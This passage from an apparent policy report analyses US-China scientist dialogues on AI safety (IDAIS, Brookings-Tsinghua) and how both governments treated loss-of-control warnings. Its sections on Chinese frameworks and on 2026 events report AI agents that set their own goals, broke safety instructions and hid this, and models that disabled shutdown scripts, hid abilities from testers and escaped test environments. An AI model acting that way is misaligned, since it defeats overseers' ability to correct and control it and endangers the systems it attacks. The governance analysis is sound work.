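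Progress was slow. The same teams of experts met through several American administrations, and Brookings (2025) says they found early on that they had no shared definitions of key AI terms. They published a glossary in August 2024, but some definitions may still have differed, since Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* refers to "parallel glossaries". They also agreed that people should remain in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi affirmed three months after the glossary came out. Brookings was proud of that, but the sequence doesn't prove that the presidents took the idea from the dialogue.

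Edelman, who discussed the dialogue's work on stage with his Chinese counterpart Xiao Qian, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the dialogue depends on "mutual interest" because the two governments do not trust each other. The shared interest he described was in avoiding a conflict that neither side intended. Hinton made almost the same argument about AI takeover.

In September 2026 two participants published more detailed proposals, which The Straits Times described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems.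 He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

The danger they worry about is close to loss of control. A military system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might be unable to tell that nobody had ordered the attack. One side's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack. This framing lets an American and a Chinese expert propose limits on both armies without accusing either. Loss of control therefore seems to help even in talks about war, because it is one example of a harm that neither government wants. Terrorism is another, which is probably why misuse worked just as well for the scientists in London.

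The results are still modest. Sisson and Jiang made separate proposals rather than a joint statement, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", the dialogue's most successful phrase, because the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The experts had apparently not agreed on its meaning after almost seven years of dialogue. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, also wants the two countries to recognise each other's national security red lines, and suggests starting with an academic discussion of how to rank the risks.

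Agreement gets harder when a rule covers more than nuclear launches. Both governments declined to join the declaration, even though the Chinese delegate at the summit called for weapons to remain under human control and urged countries to abandon their "obsession with absolute military advantage". Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches probably didn't require either army to give up anything it wanted, but a broader rule on military AI might.

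### Other explanations for the agreement

One explanation is that the participants already agreed. The organisers' guide had recommended people who would engage constructively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 senior AI scientists and only 15 worry about losing control of AI. The organisers could still have filled all 13 Chinese places in Beijing from those 15, and the statement would have looked the same as if 85 were worried. Selection can't fully explain the agreement, since the signatories from Zhipu AI and ByteDance had not voiced major concerns before. But the possibility of selection is a strong reason not to treat the signatures as a measure of how persuasive the danger is.

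Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. On AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write papers with Americans, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. Scientists who read the same journals and write papers together can probably agree on a technical statement more easily than diplomats can.

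This explanation has limits. Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, and the data do not show whether the IDAIS signatories had worked together. Several signatories aren't AI researchers, including Fu Ying, the former vice minister, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. A shared profession would also make it easier to agree on any technical danger, including misuse.

Signing was easy because an unofficial signature binds nobody. Zhang HongJiang signed a call for more spending on safety than he then argued for in public. Similarly, the two governments' agreements at Bletchley, in Lima and on the incident channel limited almost nothing that either wanted to do. In Geneva, they agreed on nothing, and according to American accounts, Chinese officials suspected a trap. Casper and Mindermann say openly that agreeing on research priorities serves everyone "at little to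 no competitive cost".

The size of the concession required fits the outcome in all eight cases in the table, whereas the type of danger fits it in two. This is partly because concessions are easy to judge in hindsight, and a critic could call anything the governments accepted a small one. The size of the concession is still the best single explanation, and it can be tested. If it is correct, the two governments will agree to warn each other about runaway systems long before they agree to stop building systems that might run away.

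The IDAIS scientists avoided the hardest subjects, military AI and the dispute over chips, which surely made signing easier. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue shows that leaving out military AI wasn't strictly necessary, but its experts needed five years to produce a glossary and a principle about nuclear launches, while the IDAIS scientists agreed on five red lines in two days. There seems to be no comparable success on export controls. Xiao thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, which in effect means working around such disputes.

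Concern about loss of control may have mattered most in bringing the scientists together, before anyone signed anything. The Beijing meeting was about artificial general intelligence, and Yoshua Bengio explained its purpose as the need to "avoid future catastrophic outcomes of AGI", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Several of the donors share this concern. Without it, the scientists might never have met, even if their statements could have been about something else.

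### Which safety research can rivals share?

The danger may matter more once the two sides try to work together. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which the parties acknowledge a shared view and act separately, from collaboration, in which they do something jointly. The IDAIS statements are coordination. Collaboration is riskier, and the researchers name four ways in which it could go wrong:

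- It could make dangerous AI abilities more advanced everywhere.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then considered four kinds of technical work.

| Kind of work | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
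| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival hides a way to cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments steer the standard to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses or tampers with it |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | Testers reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

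They judged that verification and protocols would be easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can often be limited to confirming a claim that a company has already made, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory only with approved cameras and sensors. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, to guard against hidden ways of cheating.

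These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they may lean towards optimism because the researchers are close to IDAIS. But their ranking depends on what partners would have to reveal, which doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. A shared definition of an AI incident would cover both a criminal's attack and a runaway agent. A joint test of hacking ability would be sensitive whether the hacker was a person or an AI system acting on its own.

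One advantage of focusing on loss of control is that scientists don't need secret military knowledge to test whether a model copies itself. Researchers in Shanghai and London already run such tests with ordinary computers and published software. Testing whether a model could help someone design a nuclear warhead does require military secrets.

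## Did the Chinese government take up the scientists' warnings?

The Chinese government now describes the danger of losing control of AI in much the same terms as the IDAIS scientists, and it has put some of those terms into guidance for companies. It has not written the Beijing red lines into law, and no Chinese official seems to have publicly credited IDAIS with any policy. But several Chinese signatories advise the government, so they could have influenced it without any public record.

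### Degrees of influence, and the example of Pugwash

Scientists can influence a government to different degrees:

1. Access: officials meet the scientists and listen to them.
2. Shared language: officials begin to describe the danger as the scientists do.
3. Adopted rules: the government writes limits into laws, standards or treaties.
4. Changed behaviour: companies, ministries or armies do something they would not otherwise have done.

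Each step is harder to trace to the scientists than the one before, because many other people have usually shaped a rule by the time a government adopts it.

The Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings to which people often compare IDAIS, clearly reached the second step. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to ban nuclear tests, partly because Moscow suspected foreign inspectors of spying. At the Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, unmanned stations that would record the tremors from underground explosions. Three months later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy a few such stations in a letter. But the two sides still disagreed about inspections, and their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

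Pugwash may have achieved more on missile defence. Many American experts thought that defences against nuclear missiles would only push the other side to build more missiles. Two American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, who rejected it because defences seemed harmless to them. The Soviet premier gave the Americans much the same answer in 1967. Yet in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting each to two defended sites, and neither ever completed more than one.

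Political scientists have studied how much of this Pugwash caused. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that American experts developed the theory of arms control and persuaded their own government before spreading it to Soviet experts, partly through Pugwash. Matthew Evangelista's 1999 book, which could draw on Soviet sources that became available after the Cold War, gave Soviet scientists a larger part, because those with foreign contacts carried the arguments to their leaders. He also thought that in the centralised Soviet system an adviser who reached the leader could change policy quickly, but only if the leader wanted to listen. Missile defences were expensive and easy to overwhelm, so the two governments might have limited them even without Pugwash.

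The Chinese system is also centralised, which makes the signatories' access important, but their influence is harder to trace. Historians can follow the idea of unmanned stations from a meeting to a leader's letter because it was so specific, whereas "human control" is too common a phrase to follow in this way. Outsiders also cannot read the Chinese leadership's files on AI.

### How close are the signatories to the state?

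Some of the scientists are very close to the Chinese government. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) described a group of elite scientists "with the Communist Party's ear", and most of those it named have signed IDAIS statements.

| Scientist or official | Part in IDAIS | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Co-founder | Heads Tsinghua University's College of AI; China's only Turing Award winner |
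| Zhang Ya-Qin | Co-founder | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research |
| Xue Lan | Signed in Beijing | Adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance |
| Fu Ying | Signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi | Signed in 2023 and in Beijing | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
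| Wei Kai | Signed in Shanghai | Works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated standards body |

Xue probably has the best access to senior leaders. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he has lectured at three study sessions of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session that experts use these sessions to inform senior leaders. That session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018, but its lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, does not seem to have signed an IDAIS statement.

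The signatories' clearest institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Yao and Zhang publicly urged China to create an AI safety institute in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?*. CnAISDA launched seven months later at the AI summit in Paris, where Yao and Xue spoke, and presented itself as China's version of such an institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and Wei among its leaders, and Fu has been its main public voice.

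*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how the institute came about. It calls the institute a victory for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophe, and says a speech by Xi Jinping suggests that the group may be influencing him. But it traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a few scientists in the late 2010s, before IDAIS began. Its summary's examples of what made the subject respectable include the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, neither of which was part of IDAIS. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also dates the shift in China's debate to the two years before August 2024, a period that began more than a year before the first IDAIS dialogue.

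CnAISDA's powers are modest. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and that it does not test models itself, although some of its member institutions do. They found its claim to government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted that it had announced no director and had not explained what its ten listed experts do. It is very different from the emergency authorities the Venice signatories had asked for. It has given the scientists a better platform, which counts as the first step on the scale.

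### What did officials say before the dialogues?

"Controllability" (可控) was already an established theme of Chinese AI policy before IDAIS, but its meaning varies. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's 2026 conference speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. A chatbot that criticises the party is uncontrolled in the political sense, even if it does exactly what its developer intended.

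Some older texts come much closer to the scientists' meaning. In September 2021 the state's expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms requiring that people be able to halt an AI system at any time and that AI always remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired the committee, so when he signed the Beijing red lines two and a half years later, he was endorsing a principle it had already adopted for China. On human control in general, Chinese policy may have influenced the dialogues as much as they influenced it.

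China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising signals on AI governance from China* quotes the speech, in which he also asked countries to prevent "risks beyond human control". The government's Global AI Governance Initiative repeats the demand that AI always remain under human control. It came out on 18 October 2023, about two weeks before the scientists published their first statement.

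### What changed after them?

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes how AI might escape human control, which the older texts do not. TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, issued it in September 2024, six months after the Beijing meeting. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI.

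| Date | Text | What it adds on loss of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people | Non-binding |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Little: its safety passage covers testing, emergency response and misuse | Diplomatic proposal |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "Preventing loss of control" becomes a principle; emergency off-switches | Non-binding |
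| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | Joint guidelines from three agencies |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI that improves itself might outrun human control; models might deceive testers | Non-binding |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. The committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control. It proposed almost nothing to address this, as its measures against ethical risks are limited to filtering data to prevent discrimination and having emergency controls in important sectors such as government and infrastructure.

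The second version, which TC260 adopted on 15 September 2025, treats the subject more seriously. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. The appendix says people should keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also imagined an AI system making a sudden leap in intelligence and then starting to seek power, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A later commentary on the regulator's website referred to AI "breaking loose" and to threats to human survival.

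In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 wrote that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. A box describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The last example closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face. The committee also wants researchers to develop consensus principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which is probably the closest these frameworks come to the red lines the scientists asked for.

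Xi himself was slower to take up the warnings. In July 2026 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", as NDTV's *Explained* reports. That phrase was not new, but he also spoke of "loss of control" (失控). He had used this term in January about future technologies in general, but Arcesati knew of no earlier occasion when he had applied it specifically to AI.

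### Did the wording come from the scientists?

The simplest check is to compare the five Beijing red lines with the frameworks. All five dangers now appear in some form.

| Beijing red line | Similar passage in the Chinese frameworks |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | AI replicating itself (1.0); AI improving itself (3.0) |
| Power seeking | AI "seeking for external power" (1.0) |
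| Assisting weapon development | Non-experts needing far less skill to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons (1.0) |
| Cyberattacks | Automated attacks (1.0); agents that decide by themselves to attack (3.0) |
| Deception | Models that deceive testers and hide their abilities (3.0) |

The overlap between the committee's 2024 list and the Beijing statement has explanations other than the scientists' influence. In March 2023, a year before the Beijing meeting, OpenAI published an account of its GPT-4 tests that covered resource acquisition, self-replication and power seeking together, and Chinese specialists surely read it. The committee's list also includes AI becoming self-aware, which the scientists did not mention, so its drafters probably drew on a wider discussion that included IDAIS.

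TC260's frameworks also describe these as risks to manage, not as red lines that no system may cross. The 2024 framework came closer to the scientists' position by recommending registration for AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning ability. The scientists had asked for something very similar in March 2024, but so had the Chinese legal scholars who published a draft AI law that month.

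The Venice signatories proposed "early-warning thresholds" in September 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, CnAISDA circulated documents that proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. An anonymous guest author on ChinaTalk thought the official account of the Politburo session two months later echoed those documents, and concluded that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top". The link between Venice and CnAISDA is fairly strong, since Fu Ying signed in Venice and speaks for CnAISDA. The link between CnAISDA and the Politburo is weaker, because the resemblance in language is a matter of judgement and early warning is a common idea in Chinese emergency planning. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) puts self-reliance in its title, although Xi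 also called for new AI laws and for monitoring of technological risks.

In May 2024 Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told ministers at the AI summit in Seoul about the "five red lines" from Beijing. He asked for international agreement on them, continuous testing for early signs that a system was approaching one, and plans for what to do if one was. Nothing he published suggests that the Chinese delegation took up the proposal.

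Events may explain the later changes better than any statement does. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argued in DigiChina's forum on the speech that Chinese decision makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that the gap has narrowed, they have more reason to care. TC260 cited industry reports of models misbehaving. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, asked for vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done exactly that seven weeks earlier, and the Chinese government would probably have reacted even if it had never heard of IDAIS. The scientists may still have made a difference by ensuring that officials could call on experts who had already thought about the problem.

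### Rules and behaviour

The frameworks are not binding, but Chinese guidance often leads to binding rules. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second framework, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect guidance to become binding much faster in China than in the United States. The standards in force so far concern content more than loss of control, which fits their view that the party's main interest in regulating AI has been political speech.

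The May 2026 policy on agents goes furthest on control. In it, the cyberspace regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Tse told CNA would be the first in the world. Depending on its content, the standard could make part of the scientists' agenda enforceable, but requiring agents to have an off-switch would still fall well short of banning systems that can copy themselves.

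Other work addresses more ordinary risks. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), a new state-led set of tests covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These problems matter to customers, but a model could pass such tests and still cross every red line.

Changed behaviour is much harder to find. According to Concordia AI (2025), 17 Chinese companies had endorsed safety commitments by early 2025, but these were voluntary. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the conference where Xi spoke about control. A month later, CNA reported, the model got out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute. There is no sign that officials had delayed the model's release to test whether it could do this.

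The government can delay the release of AI models. In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules on generative AI. But nobody has shown that concern about losing control of a model has delayed a release.

Supervision is also fragmented. After the September 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the cyberspace regulator had recently called for safety testing and safeguards against loss of control, but that China had no central body for AI safety. Several agencies share the work, and some lack the technical skill for it. Many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' strongest models, which is a serious weakness in a system that depends on tests. Some of the signatories can advise ministers but probably also lack the power to inspect models at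 companies such as Moonshot.

### Is the concern sincere?

Sceptics suspect that Chinese officials talk about safety for other ends, above all relief from American export controls. TC260's frameworks give this view some support. In both 2024 and 2026 they listed other countries' export restrictions as a safety risk, because these could cut off supplies of chips and software. In Geneva, Chinese officials had also turned from AI risks to complaints about export restrictions. When one of China's seven highest officials warned at Davos in early 2025 about unrestrained competition in AI, he may have shared the scientists' fear of a reckless race, but he also represented a country whose progress in AI the United States was trying to slow.

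China also wants to lead, and a government with that ambition needs to sound responsible about AI. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Singer and colleagues thought the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

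Sheehan and Singer make the best case that Framework 2.0 mainly addresses Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, even though it came with an English translation. They point out that the regulator released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week. The first version had already produced domestic standards. Telling Chinese developers to build off-switches also does nothing to ease American chip controls. But the framework is only guidance, so the government gave up little by issuing it. A compulsory standard that Chinese companies disliked would be better evidence that the government had taken up the scientists' warnings.

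The party may also fear loss of control for its own reasons. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's. This motive differs from the scientists' fear of extinction and may be more dependable, since the party has always taken threats to its power seriously. But it could lead officials to focus mostly on what models say about politics. Arcesati was not sure that Chinese leaders worry about systems with the wrong aims in the way foreign safety researchers do. She cited an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, in which human control seemed to have a broader meaning that included preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

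The foreign ministry complained of fearmongering after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, which seemed to confirm the sceptics' view. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) omits Amodei's remarks about China, which makes the ministry look more hostile to caution than it may have been. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Associated Press, in Business Standard, 2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was answering a question about Amodei's essay, which warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger".

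A day later, Guo said that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Framework 3.0 had come out on the day of his first remark. It seems Beijing objected to Americans setting the pace and keeping China behind, but was willing to discuss the danger itself. State media made the same distinction. China Daily compared the American companies' plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, and the Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Rejecting a slowdown does not mean rejecting the IDAIS statements either, because the signatories had asked for limits on particular systems rather than a general slowdown.

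The government's economic priorities raise a more serious doubt. TC260's framework warns about AI improving itself, but it also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that artificial general intelligence is a top-priority project in the party's technology planning. If so, the state is trying to build the kind of system that the scientists most feared losing control of. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth, depending on how confident leaders feel about their technology and economy. If this pattern holds, stricter rules could follow now that Chinese models are strong, but a weak economy could just as easily delay them.

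Chinese officials also see American AI itself as a danger. On 13 September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Framing AI as a threat from an adversary supports building strong Chinese models for defence, which works against restraint.

Lee and Hedlin report that the government has sent officials from the cyberspace regulator and the planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. If officials held back a model because it had broken out of a test environment, as Kimi K3 did, that would be the first clear case of the warnings changing what China does. But Arcesati had already noted in July that talk of restricting Chinese open models might come from a fear of leaking know-how to foreigners. A delay for that reason would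 have nothing to do with the scientists, and outsiders might not be able to tell which reason was behind it.

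## Did Washington and other governments take them up?

No American official seems to have publicly cited IDAIS as a reason for any decision. The Trump administration returned to talks with Beijing about AI in 2026, but the officials who explained the change pointed to a new American model that was unusually good at hacking. The dialogues had a clearer influence outside the two governments, especially on an international campaign for red lines. That campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline at the end of December 2026.

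### What did American officials know of the dialogues?

Officials could easily find the Beijing red lines. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University in Washington, includes the IDAIS statement in AGORA, its public collection of AI governance documents. Two founders of the dialogues, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, before the dialogues began. A senator's worry about losing control of AI could have come from that hearing.

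Biden signed his main order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, the day before the organisers published the first IDAIS statement, so the order cannot have come from it. The delegation that raised runaway AI in Geneva in May 2024 might have read the Beijing red lines, but Biden and Xi had authorised those talks the previous November. The organisers reported a session with senior Chinese officials in Beijing, but no comparable session with American officials seems to be public. If an unofficial dialogue influenced Washington at all, the one between Brookings and Tsinghua is more likely, since its experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launches before the two presidents did.

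American officials may also have reasons not to mention IDAIS. The Trump administration complained in its AI Action Plan that some international efforts on AI "have been influenced by Chinese companies", according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Executives from Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed the Beijing statement, so an official who quoted it would invite the same complaint. The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence that officials ignored the scientists, but there is no public evidence that they listened.

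### The case against talking to China about AI

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they see AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States has to win by going faster.

One suspicion is that China would use talks to catch up by pleading that it is behind, winning easier terms and then closing the gap. The newspaper cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration as precedents. People in Washington now think both left American companies at a disadvantage.

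The distribution of computing power gives this argument some support. The United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Tanner and colleagues summarise. If the two governments capped the computing power for any training run at a level that Chinese companies could only just reach, the cap would apply to both countries, but only American companies would have to change their plans.

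A red line on AI that improves itself raises a similar problem. Chinese officials say they are focusing on uses of AI throughout the economy, not on artificial general intelligence. If that is true, the red line would restrict American laboratories almost exclusively. Many Americans doubt it, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described their suspicion that the stated focus is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, thinks China is behind because its laboratories lack computing power, and that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". If he is right, Beijing would have good reason to welcome a pause while its companies obtained more chips.

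These objections are to limits, and the talks have not produced any so far. If China asks for limits later, Washington could refuse them.

David Sacks's complaint that the United States can't verify what China is doing also applies mainly to limits. Lonergan notes that the September arrangements contain no means of verification or enforcement. A warning system can probably work without either at first, because a government that receives no warning is no worse off than before, unless it assumes that silence means there is no danger.

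In April 2026 the White House science office also accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale and deliberately removing their safeguards. Such copying is a reasonable ground for doubting the value of safety talks with China. But if unprotected copies of American models are spreading there, that is also a reason to raise the subject with Chinese officials.

The hardest disagreement is about the American lead. Trump believes that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent calls the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead helps against a rival, or against criminals who use a rival's models, but it doesn't protect a country from its own systems, such as the American agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

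Supporters could answer that a country far ahead has time to stop and fix its mistakes, but this is true only if its leaders are willing to stop. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), although he also promised to lead safely and responsibly.

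### The case for talking

Several former officials defend talks as a way to learn about China. Chow reports that former export control official Jeannette Chu called them a form of "self-preservation" for the United States.

Most of the objections don't apply to this argument, since it requires neither trust nor verification. A Chinese delegation that only wants to catch up will still reveal something about what it lacks. But Chinese delegates also learn from Americans, who are ahead and so have more to give away. The argument also supports only attending meetings, not agreeing on anything, and a delegation looking for the other side's weaknesses will probably say little about its own. The IDAIS scientists wanted talks for a very different reason, which was that both countries face the same danger.

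Bessent gave a milder explanation in public, saying that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, as with any cross-border activity. Lonergan adds a military reason, that AI advising commanders could contribute to unintended escalation even if neither country lets a machine launch nuclear weapons. The Chinese government warned of "strategic miscalculation" in a 2021 position paper on military AI, so both sides have at least acknowledged the problem.

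On balance, the case for talks is stronger than the critics' case while the talks cover warnings and information, but less so once they turn to equal limits for unequal competitors. The scientists' Beijing plan consists mostly of limits, so an American sceptic would find much more to object to in it than in anything the two governments have agreed.

### Why did Washington move in 2026?

| Event | What followed in Washington | Evidence of a link |
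|---|---|---|
| IDAIS red lines, March 2024 | Officials raised runaway AI in Geneva in May | None public |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Officials explored reviving talks with China | Officials gave it as the reason |
| IDAIS London statement, April 2026 | Trump and Xi discussed AI talks in May | None public, though the subject was similar |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Officials proposed an incident channel in September | Plausible, but officials did not spell it out |
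| AI companies' calls to slow down, September 2026 | AI was at the top of the Trump–Xi agenda | Timing, and commentators' accounts |

Mythos seems the most likely cause of Washington's new interest in talks. In May, Jake Sullivan said the administration's lack of interest had "all changed in the past few weeks", and a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the summit "to open up a conversation". Two and a half years of IDAIS statements had produced no comparable change. The scientists had mostly asked officials to believe a forecast, whereas Mythos already existed, and even an official who had never thought about loss of control could easily imagine a criminal using Mythos against a bank.

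The London signatories met in April, the month Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and warned about the danger Bessent cited in May as the reason for talks. They described systems that find flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which sounds like Mythos. The simplest explanation is that the scientists and the officials were reacting to the same model. A signatory may have spoken privately to someone in the administration, but no account of this is public.

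The July break-in probably made an incident channel seem more useful, but Bessent did not treat it as a case of AI escaping control. On 21 September he told CNBC that the company's management was responsible, not a swarm of AI agents, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. He used the case to support Trump's idea of appointing an official to oversee AI.

That same day the UN's scientific panel on AI published a report on the break-in. Its members wrote that the agents had set their own goals, knowingly broken safety instructions and hidden this. Both accounts can be true, because managers decide how much freedom agents have. But Bessent's account suggests that companies need better managers, while the panel recommended limiting agents' tools and building mechanisms to cut them off. By the end of that week, Bessent had named uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for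 talks with China.

The companies' own warnings may have mattered more than the scientists' because people tend to listen when a manufacturer calls its product dangerous. Two days after Dario Amodei's essay, the Atlantic Council put AI at the top of the agenda for the Trump–Xi meeting because of fears of catastrophe. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) also gave the company leaders' warnings as the reason for urgent work on international law. But Trump and Xi had already discussed talks in May, so the warnings can explain only the urgency. Trump also rejected the slowdown that Amodei wanted.

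The scientists could have influenced Washington through the companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, for example, signed the Venice statement. But Anthropic's founders set up the company in 2021, two years before the first dialogue, because they thought other developers neglected safety.

American policy has also moved towards some of the scientists' requests. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order on advanced AI that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, six weeks after the London meeting.

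| What the IDAIS scientists wanted | Nearest American measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models | A classified process for designating "covered frontier models" | Any licence or permit, which the order rules out |
| Tests before release | Up to 30 days' government access before release, and testing agreements with five developers | A legal duty to take part |
| Early access for defenders | A Treasury clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws | Compulsory participation |
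| Red lines | None | Everything |

The order does not directly mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to identify which models it covers. Two of the five testing agreements date from 2024. The government also put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, which led several partner countries to ask whether they could rely on American models. The hold resembles the delayed releases that the London signatories wanted, but nobody has shown that their statement prompted it.

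### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments asked for a regular scientific report on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Bengio chairs it, and the other three founders of IDAIS are among its senior advisers. The report is probably the official project in which the four founders have had the most say, but its mandate came from the summit, not from IDAIS.

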